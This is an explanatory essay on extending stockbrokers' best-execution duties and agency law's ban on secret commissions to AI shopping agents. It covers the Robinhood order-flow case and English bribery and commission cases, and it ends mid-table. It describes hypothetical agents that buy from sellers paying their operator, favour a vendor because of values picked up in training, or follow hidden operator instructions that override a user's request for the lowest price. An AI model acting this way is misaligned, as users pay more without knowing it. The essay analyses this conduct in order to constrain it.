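# Best-execution duties for AI agents that buy and book on a user's behalf

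## What it would mean for a shopping agent to owe its user the best available terms

A shopping agent is AI software that finds, chooses and buys or books goods and services for a user. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next prompt, it can compare offers on several websites and pay with a stored card. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that have built agents into their browsers and apps since early 2025. Some of these companies also earn money from sellers, so lawyers and consumer advocates have asked whether the company behind a shopping agent should have to make a diligent effort to get its user the best available terms, as a stockbroker must for an investor. They have also asked whether the company may take a seller's money while its agent chooses among sellers.

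*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it on sale at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget and looks to the user like a saving of $50, but nothing on the screen shows that the saving could have been $75. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem, and write that a human agent who did the same would have violated the duty of loyalty.

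An agent can pay more and still get the best terms. In another of their examples, a person has up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. and picks UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75. That choice is reasonable if the post has been unreliable lately, because the extra $20 buys reliability the sender wants. The best terms depend on what the user asked for, and can include delivery, reliability or a right to return the goods as well as price. In the $450 purchase, however, the extra $25 buys the user nothing because the item is the same.

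### Three failures behind one price

The agent could have paid $450 instead of $425 for three reasons. It may have searched too narrowly and missed the $425 offer. It may have found both offers but compared them incorrectly, for instance by adding a shipping fee that the cheaper seller does not charge. Or it may have compared them correctly but bought the more expensive one because that seller pays the operator, the company that offers the agent to the user. This last failure is steering, and it is what happens in Riedl and Desai's story.

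Agents make mistakes often enough without any steering. In February 2025 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that an OpenAI agent had bought him a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and delivery. Riedl and Desai class this as an errant tool, software that goes beyond the user's wishes, and do not suggest that the seller had paid to get the order. The case also shows why an agent needs to compare offers on their all-in cost, which is the price plus shipping, taxes and compulsory fees, minus any discount the user can actually get.

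The law of agency already has names for these faults when a human commits them. The standard American summary of that law is the Restatement, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and lawyers, compiles from court decisions. Under the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first within the scope of the task. Sitkoff (2024), a scholar of fiduciary law, finds general duties of loyalty and care in every fiduciary relationship.

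Narrow search and bad comparison fall under the duty of care. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent must act "with the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". This is a standard of effort and skill, so a careful agent can miss the $425 offer without breaching it. Steering falls under the duty of loyalty, which an agent can breach however careful it is. The Restatement forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business without the principal's informed consent. An agent that accepts such a payment without consent is in breach even if $450 was the lowest price anywhere.

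A general duty of loyalty is needed because nobody can write complete instructions. The user who typed "under $500" would not have thought to add "and do not favour sellers who pay you". The duty fills that gap. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual aims of AI training, making a model helpful, honest and harmless, do not fill it. The agent in their example was helpful and did no harm that the user could see.

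The three failures can overlap. *The Agentic Commerce Frontier*, a trade newsletter, points out that a seller's money can affect a search well before the final ranking. Its July 28, 2026 issue gives the example of a laptop search in which payment might help a product into the candidate set (the offers that the agent compares) or affect when the agent stops looking. If the operator has connected only the merchants who pay, the resulting thin search looks like carelessness, but the cause is a conflict of interest. The newsletter also acknowledges that a merchant may do well for an innocent reason, because it supplies better product data.

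An agent can also be disloyal without any hidden payment. In a later variant, Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that buys a record player for $350 when another vendor sells an identical one for $300. The agent prefers the more expensive vendor because that vendor is committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the AI model picked up in training. A ban on hidden payments would not cover this purchase, but Desai and Riedl still treat it as a loyalty problem because something other than the user's interest determined the choice.

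### Why the duty falls on the operator

In computer science, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. In law, an agent must be a person, which can include a company. According to the legal writer Dalton Powell, the Restatement treats a computer program as a mere instrumentality of the person who uses it. Desai and Riedl add two practical reasons to distinguish software from legal agents. Software cannot consent to act for anyone, and it is not deterred by the threat of damages or lost pay, as human agents are.

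A federal appeals court took a similar view of shopping software in August 2026, though it decided nothing about loyalty. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking statute over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon's site for its user. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the Ninth Circuit held that the word means a person. The assistant, "however advanced", was a tool, and the user was the one who accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, stresses that the ruling is narrow, because the court relied on the fact that Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's, and the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents.

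If software cannot owe the duty, the candidates are the companies behind it, some of which would rather avoid it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, and the airline later argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl cite the case to warn against treating software as a legal person, because companies would then use the software to avoid liability.

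The duty falls most naturally on the operator because it controls what leads an agent to steer users toward particular sellers. The operator makes the deals with sellers and receives the money. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads along with the user's request and that the user normally does not see. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, the platform's instructions took priority, followed by those of the developer who built the product and then the user's. A hidden instruction to prefer one seller could therefore override a request for the lowest price.

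Genasci Smith and colleagues would go further and put a duty of loyalty on the company that trained the underlying model as well as the one that deploys it. These are often the same firm, but when they aren't, it is hard to see what loyalty would require of a model developer that doesn't know about the deal with the $450 seller. Holding the operator to the duty under existing law is a harder problem. If the assistant is the user's tool, the operator can say that it only supplied the tool and never agreed to act for anybody.

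### A shop's assistant, a marketplace's assistant and a buyer's agent

How much a user may expect depends on the kind of assistant, and The Agentic Commerce Frontier separates three. A merchant assistant, such as Walmart's Sparky, works inside one shop. Users can expect Sparky to make true statements about Walmart's goods and prices but not much more, and they should not expect it to mention a rival's lower price. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. They read this as a sign of what the assistant is for. But people who already spend a lot may be the first to try a new feature, which weakens the evidence. The newsletter raises the same objection to similar numbers from Amazon.

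A marketplace assistant helps people shop on a platform that hosts many sellers and may charge them commissions or sell them advertising. Its user can expect a real comparison of those sellers and labels on paid placements, but not independence. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, carries sponsored products. It also now includes "Buy for Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, so Amazon is also buying on the user's behalf outside its own marketplace. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

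The third kind, the consumer agent, remembers the user's preferences, searches across merchants and recommends what seems to suit that user best. People rely on it because it claims to act for them, and the case for a duty of loyalty is strongest for this kind of agent.

In its rules, OpenAI approves of an assistant for a shop called Acme that declines a customer's request for a competitor's product and offers similar Acme products. That seems right for a shop's own assistant, but a consumer agent that did the same would be breaking its promise. Desai and Riedl observe that an AI agent behaving this way would be acting for the company that deployed it and not for the user.

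Opinions differ on whether a consumer agent may take sellers' money. Owens and Law, of the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, want it to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria, whatever kickback another airline offers. They compare it to an estate agent, who they say cannot represent both buyer and seller. The Agentic Commerce Frontier is more open to seller funding, arguing that it can pay for people who would not buy a subscription, and that a merchant-funded discount or free warranty may make the sponsored laptop the best one. The Restatement is also less strict than Owens and Law suggest, since it lets an agent act for both sides of a deal if the agent treats them fairly and they know the material facts. On that view, the operator would be at fault for taking the money without the user's informed consent.

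Software designers have a looser notion of loyalty than the law does. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and gives priority to users. A product can be more or less loyal in this sense, but a court has to decide whether there was a breach.

### Recommending and buying

*AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) compares two ways of shopping on Amazon. Someone who searches the site sees sponsored and ordinary listings, with small labels on the sponsored ones, and can scroll past them. Someone who sends an agent gets a short list with a sentence of explanation and does not see what the agent left out.

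When an agent only recommends a product, the user can still check the recommendation before buying. The user in Riedl and Desai's example could open another tab and find the item at $425. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026), in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, report that most people verify an assistant's suggestions before they buy, especially for expensive or health-related purchases. The Agentic Commerce Frontier cites figures from the research firm NIQ showing that about 34% of consumers use AI to research products, but only about 8% let it complete a purchase.

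When the agent completes the purchase, the user loses that check. The user gets a confirmation for one item and may never learn that there were other offers. The usual protections for online payments do not help much. Desai and Riedl show that they work well against absurd purchases, such as a $24 million book, which the card company would decline. The columnist with the expensive eggs got a notice from his card company and could have disputed the charge. But the card company would not flag a $450 purchase on a $500 budget, and a user who does not know about the $425 offer would not think to dispute it.

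Buying also brings the software closer to what lawyers mean by agency because, unlike advice alone, it commits the user to a contract with a third party. Advice can still give rise to fiduciary duties, since Sitkoff explains that courts sometimes impose them case by case where one person places trust and confidence in another.

### Two legal models and a disputed question

Those who want a duty for shopping agents can borrow from two bodies of law. The broker's duty of best execution requires reasonable diligence to get a customer the most favourable terms available in the circumstances, which addresses narrow search and bad comparison. Agency law's ban on secret commissions, which are payments from the other side that the principal has not knowingly accepted, addresses steering. How much of the market an agent must search remains in dispute. Suppose the agent searches only partner merchants,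 which have agreements with its operator, and the $425 seller is not one of them. The operator can say that it found the best price among its partners, and the user can reply that nobody mentioned a limit. The operator also doesn't fully control which shops its agent can search. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store before Comet's release, and Ropes & Gray point out that the Ninth Circuit left shops free to enforce such refusals through their terms of service. A duty to search everywhere would require operators to search shops that may lawfully turn them away, while a duty limited to partners would let an operator decide by contract how much of the market its users see.

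## The broker's duty of best execution

A stockbroker, like the operator of a shopping agent, buys for customers who cannot easily see the alternatives, and some of the places it can buy from will pay it for the business. American rules on best execution date from 1968, so regulators have had decades to work out how widely a broker must search and whether it may keep these payments.

### How an order reaches a market

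When an investor taps "buy" in an app, the broker decides where the order goes. It could choose a stock exchange, but American retail brokers usually send orders to a market maker, a trading firm that buys and sells the same shares all day. The market maker may fill the order from its own holdings or pass it to another venue. Market makers quote a price at which they will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which they will sell (the offer), and earn the difference. BaFin, the German financial regulator, explains that market makers generally pass part of this margin to app-based brokers to keep orders coming, a practice called payment for order flow.

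The broker's choice of market maker affects the price because market makers fill orders on different terms. In the United States, a public feed shows the best bid and offer on the exchanges, and a market maker can offer a better price. If the lowest public offer is $20.00 and the market maker sells at $19.98, the investor gets two cents a share of price improvement. Brokers differ in how much price improvement they get, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the broker Robinhood that depended on such differences. According to the settlement order, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), most retail brokers get some price improvement on the vast majority of orders they send to market makers.

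### The American rule

Most of the detail comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Under FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a broker must use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security and trade there, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". The rule lists five factors that bear on whether the broker was diligent:

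- the character of the market for the security, including its price, volatility and liquidity
- the size and type of transaction
- the number of markets checked
- the accessibility of the quotation
- the terms and conditions of the order, as the broker received them

The duty sets no minimum number of markets that a broker must check. How many are enough depends on the security and the order. The word "market" is deliberately broad and covers any venue that may emerge, so a broker cannot ignore a new one just because it is unfamiliar. Under the accessibility factor, however, a good price counts for less if the broker cannot trade at it.

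A broker that doesn't check every order individually must conduct a "regular and rigorous" review of its results at least once a quarter, separately for each security and type of order. The review compares the executions the broker is getting with those it could get from competing markets. It covers price improvement, executions at worse than the quoted price, speed, size, transaction costs, customers' needs and the likelihood that an order with a price limit will be executed. If the broker finds material differences, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so.

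FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), which restates the guidance and asks for comments on it, adds that the broker may not limit this review to markets it already uses. A broker may deal with only a handful of firms, but it must keep checking whether others would do better. The same question arises for shopping agents that search only partner merchants. A broker also cannot transfer the duty to someone else, and it is in breach if it sends all its orders to another broker without an independent review of the results.

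The review must also cover any payment for order flow. FINRA has repeatedly told brokers not to let such payments interfere with best execution or to count them when judging the quality of a market. Together, these provisions require a broker to treat the payment as a possible cause of bad prices and never as a point in a venue's favour.

If a customer gives an unsolicited instruction to use a particular market, the broker need only follow it promptly. Some firms have tried to get more freedom by including blanket terms in account agreements that give them discretion over the time and price of a customer's orders. FINRA's position is that those orders remain subject to best execution.

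FINRA traces the duty partly to the agent's duty of loyalty in common law. But the duty also applies when the broker is the other party to the trade, selling to the customer from its own holdings. Under a rule written this way, an operator could not avoid the duty by denying that it is its user's agent.

### The European rule

Article 27 of MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on investment services, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to get clients the best possible result. Firms must consider price, costs, speed, the size and nature of the order, the chance that the trade will go through and settle, and anything else relevant. The previous directive required "all reasonable steps". ESMA's *MiFID Investor Protection Q&A*, guidance from the EU's securities regulator, treats the new wording as a higher standard.

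For retail clients, the best result depends on total consideration, which ESMA describes as the price of the instrument plus the costs of execution, close to the all-in cost of a purchase. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), which fills in the detail of Article 27, requires a firm choosing between venues to include its own fees and commissions in the comparison. The American rule is narrower because it treats the reasonableness of the broker's commission as a separate question from best execution.

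Under that regulation, a firm may use a single venue, but it must justify the choice in its written execution policy and periodically compare its results with those available elsewhere.

The EU treats client instructions much as America does. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), a firm that follows a specific instruction has met its duty for the part of the order the instruction covers. The 2026 regulation keeps the rest of the order under the normal duty. It also requires firms that let retail clients choose a venue to explain how they avoid inducing clients to pick a particular one. Without that safeguard, a broker could escape the duty by nudging clients towards its preferred venue and recording the result as their choice.

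### A duty about method

Neither rule guarantees the best price on each trade. The SEC says the American duty is to try to get the most favourable terms "reasonably available", citing *Newton v. Merrill Lynch*, a 1998 appeals court decision. ESMA's guidance refers to the best possible results "on a consistent basis".

Under the 2026 European regulation, a firm measures consistency against thresholds it sets in advance. For each class of instrument, it decides how far its prices may deviate from reference data on the wider market and what share of its trading must meet the reference values. It then tests a representative sample of orders against those thresholds, and reassesses its whole policy at least once a year. The firm can still comply when some orders miss the thresholds. The weakness is that a lax firm could choose thresholds that are easy to meet.

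A poor price on one trade does not by itself show a breach. A regulator can, however, find a breach in how a broker reviews its order routing without proving negligence on any particular trade. FINRA also warns that matching the best public quote may not be enough when a broker handles orders automatically, particularly small ones.

### What payment for order flow costs an investor

Suppose an investor wants to buy 500 shares when the lowest public offer is $20.00, and a market maker will give up five cents a share to win the order. The market maker can divide that money between a lower price for the investor and a payment to the broker. One trading firm told Robinhood that large retail brokers typically got 80% for their customers as price improvement and 20% for themselves as payment. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse. The share prices below are invented, but the splits and the $5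 commission come from the SEC's order.

| | Broker charging commission (80/20) | Commission-free broker (20/80) |
|---|---|---|
| Price improvement per share | 4 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost of 500 shares | $9,980 | $9,995 |
| Commission | $5 | $0 |
| Investor's all-in cost | $9,985 | $9,995 |
| Market maker's payment to the broker | $5 | $20 |

The customer of the commission-free broker saves $5 in commission but loses $15 of price improvement, and so ends up $10 worse off. On a 100-share order, the lost improvement is only $3, so the customer ends up $2 ahead. In every case the investor pays less than the public quote and sees no sign on the screen that another broker would have done better.

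### The Robinhood case

Robinhood began sending its customers' orders directly to trading firms in September 2016. In the negotiations beforehand, some of those firms said that paying Robinhood more would leave less money for price improvement. Robinhood explicitly offered to accept less improvement for its customers in return for more money for itself. When one firm said in mid-2017 that it would pay only a lower rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

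Robinhood's "smart order router", software meant to get good prices, sent each order to the firm that had given the most price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. But the router compared only firms that had agreed to pay Robinhood for orders. A shopping agent would have the same flaw if it ranked offers correctly but included only merchants that pay its operator. FINRA had already fined Robinhood $1.25 million in 2019 over part of this period, finding that it had sent customers' orders to four firms, all of which paid for them.

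Robinhood also had a Best Execution Committee, which met at least monthly and saw that customers were getting little price improvement. Until October 2018, the committee did not compare those results with other brokers'. A fuller internal analysis in March 2019 found that on most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would be better off at a competitor, even after paying about $5 in commission. The average customer lost more than $15 in price improvement on orders above 500 shares, and more than $23 on orders above 2,000 shares. Senior staff knew of the analysis, yet Robinhood kept claiming on its website until June 2019 that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers.

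Robinhood had partly disclosed the payments. It stated in its customer agreements that it "may" receive them, and it published the quarterly reports that SEC rules require. But from late 2016 to September 2018, it left them off the web page explaining how it made money, even though they were its largest source of revenue, and it instructed customer service staff in training documents to avoid the subject.

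The SEC (2020) found that Robinhood had misled customers and breached its duty of best execution by failing to review adequately how well it executed orders. It calculated that between October 2016 and June 2019 customers lost about $34.1 million on certain orders compared with using competing brokers, even after accounting for the commissions they saved. Some small investors may still have gained, since the figure covers only certain orders. Robinhood agreed to pay a $65 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in a settlement announced on December 17, 2020.

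### Disclosure or a ban

The United States still allows payment for order flow. A broker may accept it if it does not interfere with best execution and the broker discloses the arrangements in quarterly reports. The EU bans it for retail clients' orders. Under Article 39a of the regulation that accompanies MiFID II (published in ESMA's online rulebook), firms acting for retail clients may not receive any fee, commission or non-monetary benefit for sending orders to a particular venue. The ban took effect in March 2024, but Germany used a temporary exemption that ended on June 30, 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban*, 2026).

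The law firm A&O Shearman sets out the European reasoning in *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't* (2026). The conflict of interest begins when a broker chooses which venues to connect to, before any customer has placed an order. EU lawmakers concluded that it was incompatible with a duty to get the best result, so on this view disclosing it does not solve the problem. The Robinhood case gives that argument some support, because the required reports existed throughout and did little to stop the harm.

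A broker breaks the ban even if it passes the whole payment on to the client. BaFin has also rejected three workarounds that were circulating in the German market. In one, the market maker credits the money to the client's account, and it then moves to the broker in exchange for a lower order fee. Another puts an intermediary between the retail broker and the firm that collects the payment. The third relabels the payment as a fee to a trading venue that the broker's group owns, and returns it as profit. BaFin does let a broker trade against its clients from its own book, reasoning that the revenue then comes from the risk the broker takes. A&O Shearman point out that the conflict of interest then moves from the choice of venue to the price the broker quotes.

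Opponents of the ban say it solves the wrong problem. City AM's opinion piece *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder* (2026) argues that market makers compete for retail orders and often offer slightly better prices than the exchanges. Research by BaFin (2022) gives this some support. It compared German venues that paid for orders with the most liquid European markets and found that execution on the paying venues was mostly beneficial for smaller orders.

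These findings are consistent with the Robinhood case because the two use different benchmarks. City AM compares brokers' prices with the public quote, which both brokers beat in the worked example. Robinhood's loss appeared when the SEC compared it with other brokers. The evidence supports the European premise that payments to brokers use money that could otherwise give customers better prices. It does not establish that a ban leaves small investors better off, since they may pay for the lost revenue in fees or wider spreads.

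Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold* describes how one large German broker is adapting to the ban. Trade Republic says it now compares live quotes across all relevant liquid exchanges and fills each order at the best one, for a €1 settlement fee. Customers who want to choose the exchange themselves pay €2.

### The rules in 2026

The SEC has no detailed best execution rule of its own, but it proposed one in January 2023. Regulation Best Execution would have required detailed policies from every broker, with extra procedures and records for certain transactions with retail customers. The SEC withdrew it and 13 other proposals in June 2025 (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025). These included the Order Competition Rule, which would have required many retail orders to go through an auction before a trading firm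 could fill them internally, and a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software to interact with investors. The SEC said only that it no longer intended to issue final rules.

In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a different protection, Rule 611, which generally requires trading venues to have policies that prevent trades at prices worse than the best protected quote on another exchange. The SEC argues that markets are now fast and interconnected, and that brokers would still owe customers best execution. If the rule is repealed, customers will rely more on the broker's duty because they will lose the minimum standard that Rule 611 provides.

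FINRA responded in July with its request for comments, which closed on September 25. The law firm Sidley notes in *"FINRA Forward" Turns its Focus to Best Execution* (2026) that the notice proposes no change to the text of Rule 5310. FINRA asks whether it should create safe harbours, meaning practices that would automatically count as compliance, and whether using routing software with built-in best execution logic could count as a review of every order. It also asks how brokers use AI to route orders and whether they need guidance on it. FINRA already holds that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool a broker uses.

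The European Commission's detailed regulation on execution policies entered into force on August 12, 2026. Firms have until February 12, 2028 to comply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on firms' order execution policies under MiFID II* (2026). Britain banned payment for order flow more than a decade ago, but City AM reports that the British regulator is reviewing the ban.

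### Why the duty works for shares

Brokers can meet this duty, and regulators can enforce it, largely because share trades can be compared on price. One ordinary share in a company is the same as the next, so a buyer who pays less does not get a worse share. The public feed gives everyone a benchmark price. Firms also time-stamp their orders and trades, so an examiner can compare each execution with the best quotes when the order arrived. Robinhood's staff could measure their customers' disadvantage per order, per share and per dollar traded, and the SEC could quantify the total.

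The duty is harder to apply when some price data is missing. For securities with few quotes, FINRA requires brokers to be especially diligent and to have written procedures for finding the best market. They should look at earlier trades, for example, and generally seek quotes from other firms. FINRA is also asking brokers how they judge their results overnight, when the public price feed is not running.

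The 2026 European regulation requires a firm that trades with clients from its own book to check its price against the market price. If there is no reliable market price, the firm must use the prices of similar instruments. It may rely on its own pricing model only if those prices are also missing. A shopping agent would often have to start with the prices of similar products, because two hotel rooms can be comparable without being the same.

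## Agency law's ban on secret commissions

Best execution is hard to enforce without prices to compare. Agency law's ban on secret commissions requires no such comparison because it concerns only the payment to the agent. A user could therefore rely on the ban for hotel rooms and other purchases that have no public benchmark price. The ban also makes an agent liable even when the user has lost nothing.

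### The rule and the exception for consent

The American rule spans three sections of the Restatement. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. Section 8.02 bars the agent from taking material benefits from third parties in connection with the principal's transactions or through any other use of the agent's position.

Section 8.06 lifts the ban if the principal consents. To get valid consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. It can leave out facts the principal already knows or has chosen not to hear. The consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

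English judges reach much the same result with two rules. The no-profit rule forbids fiduciaries to make money from their position, and the no-conflict rule forbids them to let their own interest compete with their duty. *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (Reed, Hodge and colleagues, 2025), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on car-finance commissions, traces the no-profit rule to the early 18th century and describes fully informed consent as the only defence. Whoever paid or received the commission must prove that it was disclosed.

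### Liability without loss

*Hovenden v Millhoff*, an English case from around 1900, shows how strict the law is. Hovenden had bought £28,000 worth of cigars and cigarettes from Millhoff over many years, on the recommendation of its buyers. It discovered that Millhoff had been paying those buyers 2.5% of each invoice, or £700 in all. A jury found that the prices were not excessive and awarded Hovenden one farthing, a quarter of a penny. The Court of Appeal held that Hovenden could recover the full £700.

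Lord Justice Romer set out three rules in that case. Courts do not inquire into the payer's motive. They conclusively presume that the payment influenced the agent. They also assume that the price was too high by at least the amount of the payment. Romer left open whether a seller could disprove this assumption, and the Privy Council settled in 1979 that a seller could not.

These rules exist partly because Victorian judges thought it almost impossible to find out what effect a bribe had had on an agent's mind. The problem is no easier with software. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, which make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Under Romer's rules, a user who paid $450 would not have to prove why the model picked that seller.

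The other reason is deterrence. Reed and colleagues argue that people are less likely to pay a bribe if they are automatically liable for its full amount. The deterrent would be weaker if the principal first had to prove how the payer had built the bribe into the price, because that would be difficult and expensive.

Close Brothers, one of the lenders in the car-finance case, asked the Supreme Court to abolish the separate civil wrong of bribery. Its barrister, Laurence Rabinowitz, argued that liability without proof of improper motive, influence or loss was unprincipled, and that the older rules on fiduciaries protected principals well enough. The justices disagreed. Under those older rules the payer is only an accessory, and the principal must prove that the payer was dishonest, which is often difficult. Writing to Hoyle (2025) in *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, an email discussion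 among lawyers, Robert Stevens of Oxford University doubted that this separate wrong existed or should exist. But Stevens accepted that the old cases let a principal recover the money from both the payer and the agent, so the dispute is partly about the legal basis for recovery.

The assumption about price is most convincing when a seller quotes for one customer, as in *Salford v Lever* (1891), where a coal merchant promised a gasworks manager a shilling a ton and added exactly that to its tenders. The assumption is weaker when a shop charges everyone the same. If such a shop sells an item for $450 and pays an AI agent's operator $20 when the agent sends the order, the user would have paid $450 without the agent too, so receiving the $20 would be a windfall. Deterrence is a good reason to take the money from the operator, but a weaker reason to give it to this user, since all the shop's customers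 helped to fund the commission. The best answer is that letting users keep the money gives them a reason to sue, though $20 is a slight one.

### The Monte Carlo hotel

The UK Supreme Court considered who owns such a payment in *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), which involved a much larger commission. A group of investors had engaged Cedar to negotiate the purchase of the company that held a long lease on the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. The investors paid €211.5 million on 22 December 2004, and the seller then paid Cedar a fee of €10 million, a little under 5% of the price, under an exclusive brokerage agreement, according to Law Journals' *FHR European Ventures LLP & ors v Cedar Capital Partners LLC*. Estates Gazette's *Supreme Court upholds ruling on remedy for 'secret commission'* reports that a judge found in 2011 that Cedar had not sufficiently disclosed its relationship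 with the seller to the investors.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dispute was about whether Cedar held the €10 million on trust for the investors or merely owed them compensation of the same amount (UKSC Blog, *New judgment*, 2014). If Cedar held the money on trust, it had belonged to the investors from the moment Cedar received it.

The difference matters when an agent cannot pay its debts. Suppose Cedar had become insolvent with only the €10 million in its account, and owed other creditors €30 million. The investors would take all €10 million as owners, but only €2.5 million as ordinary creditors, because creditors share the money in proportion to what each is owed.

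This is also the main objection to a trust, because the other creditors have done nothing wrong and would get nothing. Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014) describes a lively academic dispute between those who made that objection and those who thought denying the trust misunderstood a fiduciary's obligation to account. The courts had also been divided. The English Court of Appeal rejected a trust in 1890, the Privy Council accepted one in 1994, and the Court of Appeal later declined to follow the Privy Council. In *FHR*, seven justices gave a single judgment in favour of the trust. The investors therefore owned the €10 million as well as the hotel company, which reduced their net cost to €201.5 million.

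### What the principal can recover

The table shows how the main remedies apply to the $450 purchase if the operator owes its user a duty of loyalty, the seller secretly paid the operator $20, and an identical item was available for $425.

| Remedy | What the user gets | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the payment | $20 | The payment and the duty of loyalty, but no loss |
| Damages | $25 | The actual loss, here the cheaper offer |
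| Rescission (undoing the purchase) | $450, in return for the item | That both sides can still give back what they received |
| Loss of the agent's fee | Some or all of what the user paid the operator | Disloyalty during the period the fee covers |

The user cannot recover all of these sums. A principal may claim both the secret payment and damages, but the court will award only one, so this user would choose the $25. A user who returned the item for a full refund would also have to give credit for the $20, because keeping both would be double recovery.

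English law has two forms of rescission. At common law, the principal can cancel the contract without going to court, but only if the parties can be put back almost exactly where they started. In equity, the rules judges developed to soften the common law, a court can make financial adjustments but may also refuse rescission. Either way, a user could return an unopened laptop more easily than undo a hotel stay. When it is too late to undo the contract, the principal can still end it for the future, which would help with a subscription.

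The Restatement allows a court to make a disloyal agent forfeit its own pay. An operator that charges users for its shopping agent could therefore lose subscription income as well as the seller's commission, though an operator that offers the agent for free has no fee to forfeit.

The seller is also at risk. Under the English tort of bribery, the payer is itself liable to the principal for the amount of the bribe. The principal must show that the payer knew it was dealing with someone's agent, but not that the payer was dishonest. A merchant that pays an operator would therefore have its own reason to check what the operator tells users.

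### Half-secret commissions

Many commissions are only partly disclosed. In *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), a couple borrowed £8,000 through a broker, who charged them a substantial fee. The lender had them sign a document stating that it paid commission to brokers "in certain circumstances". It then paid this broker £240. The couple knew that the lender might pay the broker, but not whether it would or how much.

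Lord Justice Tuckey called this a half-way house because, in his view, the payment was not secret but the borrowers had not given informed consent to it. He reasoned that someone who is told a payment may be made cannot complain of secrecy when it is, so the common law remedies for bribery were unavailable. But the borrowers were likely to be vulnerable and unsophisticated, and he thought they needed to know the amount to understand the broker's conflict of interest. The court refused to undo the loan because it considered that disproportionate, and ordered the lender to pay the borrowers £240.

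Wilberforce Chambers note that the compromise puzzled later courts, some of which read the judgment as being about dishonest assistance, although it never referred to that wrong. Reed and colleagues rejected the compromise in 2025. They reasoned that disclosure serves the same purpose at common law and in equity, which is to let the principal decide whether to accept the agent's conflict of interest. They therefore saw no sense in having two standards. Partial disclosure does not meet the single standard that remains.

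The Supreme Court did not need this point to decide the car-finance case, but it soon affected another case. Expert Tooling, a manufacturer, had bought electricity from Engie under five contracts arranged by a broker, Utilitywise. The Court of Appeal held that telling Expert Tooling a commission would be paid was not enough for informed consent without material details such as the amount, according to the New Law Journal's summary. But the court treated the commission as half-secret and required dishonesty to hold Engie liable. After the 2025 car-finance judgment, the parties agreed that Expert Tooling's appeal should succeed, and the Supreme Court awarded it the full commission, according to Hill Dickinson's *Secret commissions*.

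### The motor-finance judgment

British car dealers commonly arrange credit for their customers. In a typical deal, the dealer sells the car to a lender, the customer pays the lender in instalments with an option to buy the car at the end, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Three customers sued two lenders, Close Brothers and FirstRand, over four of these deals.

| Customer and car | Credit | Commission | Share of credit | Disclosure |
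|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcraft, Fiat 500 (2014) | £8,280 | £183.26 | 2.2% | None |
| Wrench, Audi TT (2015) | £5,995 | £179.85 | 3.0% | "May be payable", in the standard terms |
| Wrench, BMW 3 Series (2017) | £8,750 | £408.98 | 4.7% | The same clause |
| Johnson, Suzuki Swift (2017) | £6,399 | £1,650.95 | 25.8% | The same clause, and a similar line in a dealer's form |

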